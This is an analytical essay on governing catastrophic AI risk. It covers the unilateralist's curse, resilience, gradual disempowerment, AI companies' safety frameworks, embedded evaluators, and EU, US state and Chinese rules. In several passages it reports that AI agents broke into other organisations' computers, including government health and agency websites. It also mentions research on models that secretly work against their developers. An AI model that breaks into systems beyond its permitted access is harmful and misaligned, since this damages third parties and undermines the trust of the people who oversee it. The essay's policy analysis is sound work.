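Bostrom's home-made bombs are dangerous because some people want to kill. "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016), which he wrote with Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes how people with good intentions can also produce a disaster. In one example, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help others prepare defences, but it could also help somebody make a weapon. Any one of the scientists can publish without the others' consent.

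Suppose ten scientists could each publish results that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one publishes is 40 per cent. The decision falls to the most optimistic scientist, who is also the most likely to have misjudged the results. The same could happen if ten companies each decide whether to release a powerful AI model.

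Overcoming the unilateralist's curse does not necessarily require a central authority. The scientists could agree to publish only if most of them favour it. They would then publish by mistake only if at least six of the ten made the same error, which has about a three in a million chance of happening if their errors are independent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended deferring to the group in a similar way.

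But the agreement works only if everyone keeps to it. A company that expects to make billions from a release, or fears that a rival will release first, has a strong reason to trust its own judgement over the group's. Discussion can also spread errors among people, which makes the majority less reliable than calculated.

### The case for resilience

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They thought people would therefore have time to respond to most of its dangers.

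They opposed policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few approved developers. The necessary knowledge spreads easily, so they doubted that governments could enforce such limits. They also thought the limits would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses. They preferred resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, an AI model has no way to distinguish a salesman's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email service can still check the message for fraud when it arrives. They also recommended reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

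Resilience could reduce the risk from the ten developers by about as much as closing nine of them. If better defences allowed people to recover from nine out of ten accidents that would otherwise be irreversible, each developer's yearly risk of an irreversible accident would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The combined ten-year risk would fall from 63 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

Resilience also helps against dangers that nobody has predicted, but it cannot help after a failure that kills everyone or permanently removes people's ability to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor thought such scenarios too speculative to justify drastic restrictions, which they expected to make other risks worse. The AI agent break-ins of 2026 did limited damage that people could survive and learn from, but this does not show that later failures will be limited too. The case for relying on resilience weakens if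 AI capabilities improve faster than the defences against them.

The disagreement with Bostrom therefore depends on whether a single failure could be irreversible, and whether anyone can tell in advance which failures would be. Someone who thinks an irreversible failure is almost certainly impossible can reasonably regard central control as the greater danger, but the case for central control is harder to dismiss for anyone who puts the chance of such a failure at 1 per cent a year.

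### Five conditions for governing catastrophic risks

The physicist Len Fisher worked with Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the curse, on a set of requirements that gives resilience a place without relying on it alone. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, considered risks likely to harm tens of millions of people or cost trillions of dollars, including pandemics, great-power war and AI with goals that conflict with human ones. They criticised other writers for choosing a favourite form of government and then trying to fit the world to it. They began with how such risks behave and arrived at five necessary conditions:

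1. Recognition: decision-makers accept that they can rarely have certainty or full control.
2. Flexibility and speed: they can decide quickly and change course.
3. Integrated monitoring and action: they watch for important signals and act on them.
4. Cooperation and coordination: individuals, groups and countries work together.
5. Resilience and preparedness: people invest beforehand in recovering from a disaster or adapting to it.

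A central authority, or Leviathan, might act quickly but could easily overestimate how much it understands. The dispersed groups in a polycentric system can monitor many places and prepare in different ways. Fisher and Sandberg cite a proposal to spread production of food, water and power across many sites, so that no single failure cuts off everyone's supply. But dispersed groups may be slow to act together. Fisher and Sandberg mention a "law" of international cooperation, under which the least enthusiastic party tends to limit what everyone does.

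Speed and cooperation can therefore conflict. One way to reduce the conflict is to let any of several bodies order a short halt to a dangerous project, but require wider agreement to make the halt permanent. The urgent decision would then need only one body, and a mistaken halt would not last long.

Fisher and Sandberg scored 14 proposals against their five conditions. Three met all five, while a proposal for "dispersed authority" met only one. They knew of no existing system of governance that met all five. They thought the most promising proposal was a method of planning for deep uncertainty, in which officials adopt a policy, watch for signs that it is failing and prepare in advance to change it. An AI regulator could, for instance, decide before a test which result would stop a project.

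The scores should not count heavily against polycentric governance. Fisher and Sandberg derived the conditions from theory about complex networks and did not test them against past successes and failures. Their favourite proposals are mostly ways of making decisions and do not settle who has the power to make them, so either a world government or a network of independent regulators could use them to plan for uncertainty.

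### When nobody needs people any more

Gradual risks give people more time to learn than sudden ones do, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this may not make them easier to govern. In its scenario, people hand over one task after another because machines do it better or more cheaply, and eventually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. This happens without an accident or a rebellion by any AI system.

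Kulveit and colleagues point out that these systems serve people partly because they cannot run without them. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so companies have to produce much of what ordinary people want. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep enough people willing to carry out his orders.

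AI could remove governments' dependence on their citizens. If machines did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens. A government with automated police and soldiers would also have less to fear from protest. Elections might continue, but officials would increasingly rely on AI systems to write and interpret laws that few people could understand.

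In a milder version of the scenario, people remain comfortable but no longer decide much. In the worst version, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. Long before that, people's loss of influence might look like prosperity, with growing output, less crime and better public services.

People might notice that they are gradually losing control to AI and try to stop it, but competition would make this difficult. A company that keeps humans in charge of every important decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that does the same may fall behind its rivals. Companies that profit from automation can also spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion, as tobacco companies did for decades to protect their sales. Governments might replace lost wages with a public income, but people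 would then depend on the state for their income just as they were losing influence over it.

In Ostrom's long-lasting commons, officials and monitors usually answered to the users. In the disempowerment scenario, the institutions that should notice and correct the harm stop answering to people while the harm builds up. Many governments would not help much if they all faced the same pressure to automate. Like the three reviewers who rely on the same evidence, they might all fail together.

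Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Their models include feedback that worsens each problem, but none that slows it. But people organise, strike and vote, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as depositors do when they hear a rumour that their bank will fail. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to cause major conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

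Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. Jedlička is right that this is not inevitable, since governments have often restricted profitable activities, including child labour. But those reforms came when states and employers still needed workers, so they are weak evidence about a world where they don't. Oil states are a closer comparison. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. If AI follows the same pattern, people will need to secure their influence early.

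Acting early requires people to make sacrifices before they can see much harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a long-recognised tension between understanding a technology's risks and still being able to control them. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and governments may depend on it, which makes it harder to change.

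This makes it risky to leave the problem until AI has already spread. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintended risk arising from many actors, and suggests managing much of it downstream, by guiding how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Such measures would help people who lose their jobs, but they rely on governments that still have a reason to care about those people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing, and governments to protect that influence before it is gone. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

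## AI companies' safety commitments

AI companies have mostly made promises about their own conduct, whereas Valencia's farmers and America's nuclear companies made rules that they enforced on one another. The companies that can train the most capable AI models are in a similar position to those groups, since there are few of them, their leaders know one another, and an irreversible accident at one could ruin them all.

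### From Seoul to the White House

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its most advanced models. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not reduce enough, but the companies decide for themselves how much is enough.

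Anthropic published the first company framework for managing catastrophic AI risk in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones within months. Most consist of if-then rules. If tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks by late 2025.

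Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum describes good practice and funds research, and in March 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. This agreement is a little like the nuclear companies' shared database of faults, but the Forum has no inspectors and cannot punish a member.

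In the summer of 2026, the public learned that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Under the commitment, each company will introduce internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Each will also name a team to keep its models out of systems they should not enter.

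Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority will receive the audits or impose penalties. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "consequences" for breaking the accord but did not name any.

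OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a stronger body of their own since July 2026, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, and it would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. Görgen doubts that these companies are the right ones to set the reporting rules. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal, but did not tell the government until 10 September.

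### The assurance problem

Suppose two AI companies can each be careful or careless. If both are careful, each gains 10, and if both are careless, each gains 4. A company that is careful alone loses its customers and gains nothing, while its careless rival gains 8. Neither company wants to exploit a careful rival, since 10 is better than 8, but neither wants to be careful alone. Economists call this an assurance problem. In this example, a company expects to gain more by being careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too.

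Inspections can solve an assurance problem because they show each company what the other is doing. But suppose the first company to build a more powerful model takes most of the market, so that being the only careless company is worth 12 instead of 8. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and information won't help the companies without penalties.

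Safety precautions require considerable resources. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that skips such monitoring can use that computing power for training.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised in its first framework to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. The company now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list of measures the whole industry should take. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

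Anthropic called pausing development a collective action problem because the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet occurred, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

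In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons:

- Its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.
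- The American government had come to care more about competitiveness than about safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The first of these reasons is similar to the problem in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the danger began. Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act together, but it could not tell them with confidence that a model had crossed one.

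Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. These promises concern "highly capable" models, which the company defines as models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it has a significant lead |
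| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers the situation that originally worried Anthropic, a close race against a rival with weak safeguards. In that case, the company must explain its reasoning in a published risk report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report if the decision to go ahead rests largely on risks that rivals are already creating.

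The second promise is also hard to trigger because it depends on every relevant rival. If there are four rivals, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being able to show that it is safe, the chance that all four can do so is only 41 per cent. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

One Anthropic executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why others should make promises that Anthropic would not.

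Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, but it also had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. Rivals get little assurance from a promise that a company withdraws when keeping it might become expensive. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change and added new duties, including a risk report every three to six months. Ostrom's villagers also changed their rules, but they did so together, so each knew what the others would do.

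### Looser safeguards if a rival goes first

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, covers the possibility that another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if it does all of the following:

- confirms rigorously that the rival has done this
- judges that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
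- acknowledges the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a vaguer condition, under which the company's adoption of its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026 but was still using it on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

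The clause makes some sense for misuse. If a rival's model will already help anyone make a particular weapon, a second model that does the same adds little danger. The clause makes less sense for accidents. In the earlier example of ten developers who each have a 1 per cent yearly risk of an irreversible accident, the tenth adds about 0.9 percentage points to the total yearly risk, almost as much as if it were the only developer.

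The last condition is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI could be safer than a careless rival and still not be very safe. If every company adopted the same clause, one reckless release could give all of them a reason to loosen their safeguards. The problem resembles Hirshleifer's sea wall, except that each owner may now lower his own stretch to just above the lowest.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

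Companies can give one another more assurance by letting outsiders check their work. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI named its first four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages such behaviour and whether OpenAI would detect it (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, an independent laboratory, has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest training run of one type. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings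 of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms of OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

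Several researchers told NPR that these terms fell far short of OpenAI's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

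Access to staff matters because outsiders often learn of problems by talking to people, as regulators did at Peach Bottom. Outsiders have already found problems in AI too. Görgen reports that Transluce, not OpenAI, discovered that OpenAI's agents had got into the websites of two American government agencies.

OpenAI chose its own evaluators and can decide whether to invite them back, which gives the evaluators a reason to be lenient. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed assigning evaluators to companies at random. A company could then no longer favour an evaluator that had been lenient with it.

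### How well companies have kept their word

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues checked whether 16 companies had kept the promises they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 52 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so some companies with low scores may have had good security that they kept secret.

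The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five others a D or lower. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI, which may affect what it chooses to measure. In another 2025 assessment, the French non-profit SaferAI gave Anthropic the top score for managing risk, which was 35 per cent.

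In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without timely safety information. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safety framework. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" risk for cybersecurity. The framework's passage on models that can work alone for long periods calls for a report on safeguards against misaligned behaviour if a model reaches "High" in any main category, so the Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex needed such safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. The industry had no shared body that could settle which reading was correct.

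### The companies against Ostrom's eight principles

| Principle | Arrangements among AI companies in late 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and six in Washington; others can build powerful models without joining | Weak |
| Rules that fit | Safeguards depend on what a model can do, but tests are often inconclusive and careful companies bear the costs | Partial |
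| Collective choice | Each company writes its own framework, and most people at risk have no say | Weak |
| Monitoring | Outside evaluators enter by invitation; companies do not inspect one another | Partial |
| Graduated sanctions | Bad publicity, but no agreed penalties | Almost none |
| Conflict resolution | OpenAI has a procedure for disputes with its evaluators; companies have none for disputes with each other | Weak |
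| Recognition | The American president has endorsed self-policing | Strong |
| Nested institutions | An industry forum and a planned standards body, but no public authority to receive audits under the accord | Weak |

The boundary is unclear partly because the companies answer to rival governments. No Chinese company signed the White House accord. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made similar promises to a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024, but the two groups do not check on each other. An American company seeking assurance about a Chinese rival must therefore rely mostly on published documents.

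Monitoring has improved most, but Cox and colleagues' review of local commons found that it mattered most for monitors to answer to the users. An evaluator who reports to one company's board gives that company's rivals and the public much less assurance than a Valencian guard gave the farmers. Nuclear companies inspect one another, but AI companies would be reluctant to let rivals see their methods, so independent evaluators with the right to publish are probably more realistic.

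Companies have so far lost little by breaking their promises. Seven months after Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Görgen. Customers and investors may have minded the change, but evidently not enough to threaten the company's growth.

The strong score for recognition is less encouraging than it looks, because AI companies can impose much of the harm from bad rules on everyone else. In such cases, Stern wanted higher authorities to step in.

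### Scholars who apply Ostrom to AI

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's principles more ambitiously, arguing that communities could jointly govern the data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy that AI depends on. Its examples include cooperatives whose members control their pooled data, and publicly funded computers that many researchers share. The paper uses the principles to classify these projects by what they hold in common and which tasks of government they perform.

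For Garrido-Merchán, collective choice most clearly separates a commons from a company, where owners make the rules, and from a regulator, which applies rules set by law. By that test, the AI companies' frameworks are not a commons. His proposals could give more people a share in AI's benefits, but they deal mainly with access to resources. A cooperative that manages its data well has no power over a company that trains a dangerous model. Opening models to more people could even increase the number of actors able to cause an accident.

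*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles inside companies that use AI agents as well as between companies. Harré treats the principles as ways of changing the rewards in a game so that players do better by cooperating, and uses graduated sanctions in a prisoner's dilemma as an example. An agent that broke a minor rule might lose some of its permissions, and one that kept breaking rules might lose them all. This could help a company control its agents, but the company would still need a reason to impose such rules when they slowed its work.

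### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers argued that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also criticised the company for dropping its commitment to pause.

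Anthropic had defended that decision in February by arguing that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. In April it clarified in its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for the whole industry to slow down.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a careful company makes its rivals more careful or just makes them hurry. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports Anthropic's position, since its competitors copied something that took effort. But a company that competes at the frontier also gives others a reason to speed up. NPR mentions a recent METR report that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up its development of new models, which worried people who fear that AI will soon build its successors without human help.

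The companies disagree on whether the industry should slow down. Anthropic wants a government agency with the power to block dangerous releases, while Meta rejects review before release and argues that a delay of even a month could make the United States lose its lead, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. OpenAI has moved closer to Anthropic's position. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the leading companies, combined with government measures to change their incentives and help them monitor one another.

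OpenAI has since proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of agreed limits, so that no company has to hold back alone. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has not yet specified where the first limit should be or what a company would have to do to pass it.

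## National AI laws, safety institutes and proposals for one international body

OpenAI's proposal would need someone to check each developer's safeguards and stop any developer that fell short. Several governments can now do part of this. Their effectiveness depends on what each can demand of developers and on whether companies and models can move outside their jurisdiction.

### The European Commission's new powers

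The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and puts extra duties on developers of the most capable ones. These developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The extra duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

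*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of the European Commission that build on one another. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these leave doubts, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alarm, it can evaluate the model, and the developer must give it access, including to source code. It can then require changes. The strongest measures under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) are restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. Under *Article 101* (European Commission), a developer that breaks the rules, withholds information or refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

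These steps resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that applies the rules, treats talks with companies as "a first tool of choice", according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If a company offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. But at Peach Bottom, mild measures left a badly run plant open for more than two years. Nobody yet knows whether the Commission could stop a dangerous model within days.

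The office is also small, with 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By comparison, the American nuclear companies' own inspectorate has about 375 staff. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, subject to the 2027 budget. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

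The largest gap may be legal, because the EU's AI Act exempts research, but an AI system can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. The European Commission may open its first formal investigations, into OpenAI and Anthropic, in December 2026 or January 2027 over incidents that happened during tests, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

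### Three American states copy one another

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York passed a different bill, and its governor then had it amended to resemble California's more closely (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

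New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company breaks its own framework (New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026)). Developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of AI models (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*). Rules about released products can miss this internal use.

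Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), no large developer may build or run a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mainly covers owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The resulting register of developers gives the state clearer boundaries in Ostrom's sense, but unlike a licensing system, it gives the state no power to refuse a dangerous model.

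For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes' revenue. The EU's fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would equal about 11 days' revenue. The state laws therefore depend more on publicity and the prospect of a court case than on the size of the fine.

Under both laws, a state attorney general could take a disagreement like the one between the Midas Project and OpenAI to court. But companies can avoid this by changing their frameworks first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California sets no minimum standard, so a company can abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy. Either law would have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. John Bailey defends the approach in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right place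 to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring yearly outside audits of whether companies follow their own frameworks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York had passed a similar requirement and dropped it after months of industry lobbying. Without outside audits, California and New York rely largely on what companies tell them.

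The three laws are otherwise nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI supports them as the basis of a national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism". This resembles how the Ostroms expected neighbouring governments to learn from one another. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that the states could also exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

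Both conditions for the experiment are fragile. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Congress could also override the state laws. The states are just starting to build expertise. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

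### Washington, Beijing and the safety institutes

The US has no general federal law on frontier AI. In June 2026 an executive order created a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result works like a licensing system.

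Export controls normally restrict what a company may send or offer to foreigners, and violations carry heavy fines and prison sentences. Officials can impose them within days, without waiting for Congress. That speed would help in an emergency, but the government has not explained how it will use this power. In early November it was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Companies cannot plan around an unpublished limit, and citizens cannot tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

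China has had rules for public AI services since August 2023. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can ask about its training data and suspend the service. Much of the assessment concerns political content, and the rules do not cover systems that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. The rules therefore give the government strong control over what citizens can use, but are less suited to dealing with an accident inside a laboratory.

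The government AI safety institutes have technical knowledge but no coercive power. Britain founded the first in 2023. In 2024, ten members, including the United States and the EU, formed a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. Christoph reports that the network is developing shared methods for testing models and documenting the results.

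| Authority | Can it inspect? | Can it block a model? | Can it fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, including access to the model | Yes, within the EU | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal government | By agreement with the company | Yes, through export controls | For breaking export controls |
| Chinese regulators | Yes, for public services | Yes, for public services | Yes, mainly under data and cybersecurity laws |
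| California | Mostly relies on company reports | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Mostly relies on company reports | Only if the developer has not filed a disclosure | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Through yearly outside audits | No | Yes, on similar lines to the other states |
| Safety institutes | By agreement with the company | No | No |

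No authority in the table can inspect a leading laboratory in another country unless that country or the company cooperates. The EU can threaten an American company's European sales, which gives the company a reason to cooperate. It has much less influence over a developer that does not need the European market.

### The case for one institution, and the case against

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) would call these overlapping authorities a fragmented regime. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, they looked at trade, environmental and arms agreements to see whether a single international body would govern AI better.

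Their first argument for a single body was that it could be powerful. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) take its rules so seriously that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Separate institutions can also work against one another. The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. A single body would also be cheaper to take part in, because small countries and charities cannot send an AI expert to every meeting if there are many bodies.

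On the other hand, large institutions are slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Cihon and colleagues expected agreement on AI to be especially difficult because a few states have far more at stake and know far more than the rest.

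A central body can also be brittle, because the features that make it stable keep it from adapting. Companies have only one institution to lobby. If it fails publicly, governments may be reluctant to try again, and if it merely becomes useless, it may still block something better. A group of separate institutions collapses only if all of them fail.

That last comparison assumes that the institutions can replace one another. Three regulators that all oversee every developer can back one another up, like the three independent reviewers who all missed a danger only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if each regulator oversees only the developers in its own territory and has the same 20 per cent chance of failing, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one territory has no working regulator. Today's AI regulators fall between these two cases. The EU and California both oversee OpenAI, but neither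 can do much about a laboratory in Hangzhou that sells only in China.

Another difficulty is that strict rules keep countries away, so rules that every country will accept tend to be weak. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement gave it few legal duties, partly so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later withdrew.

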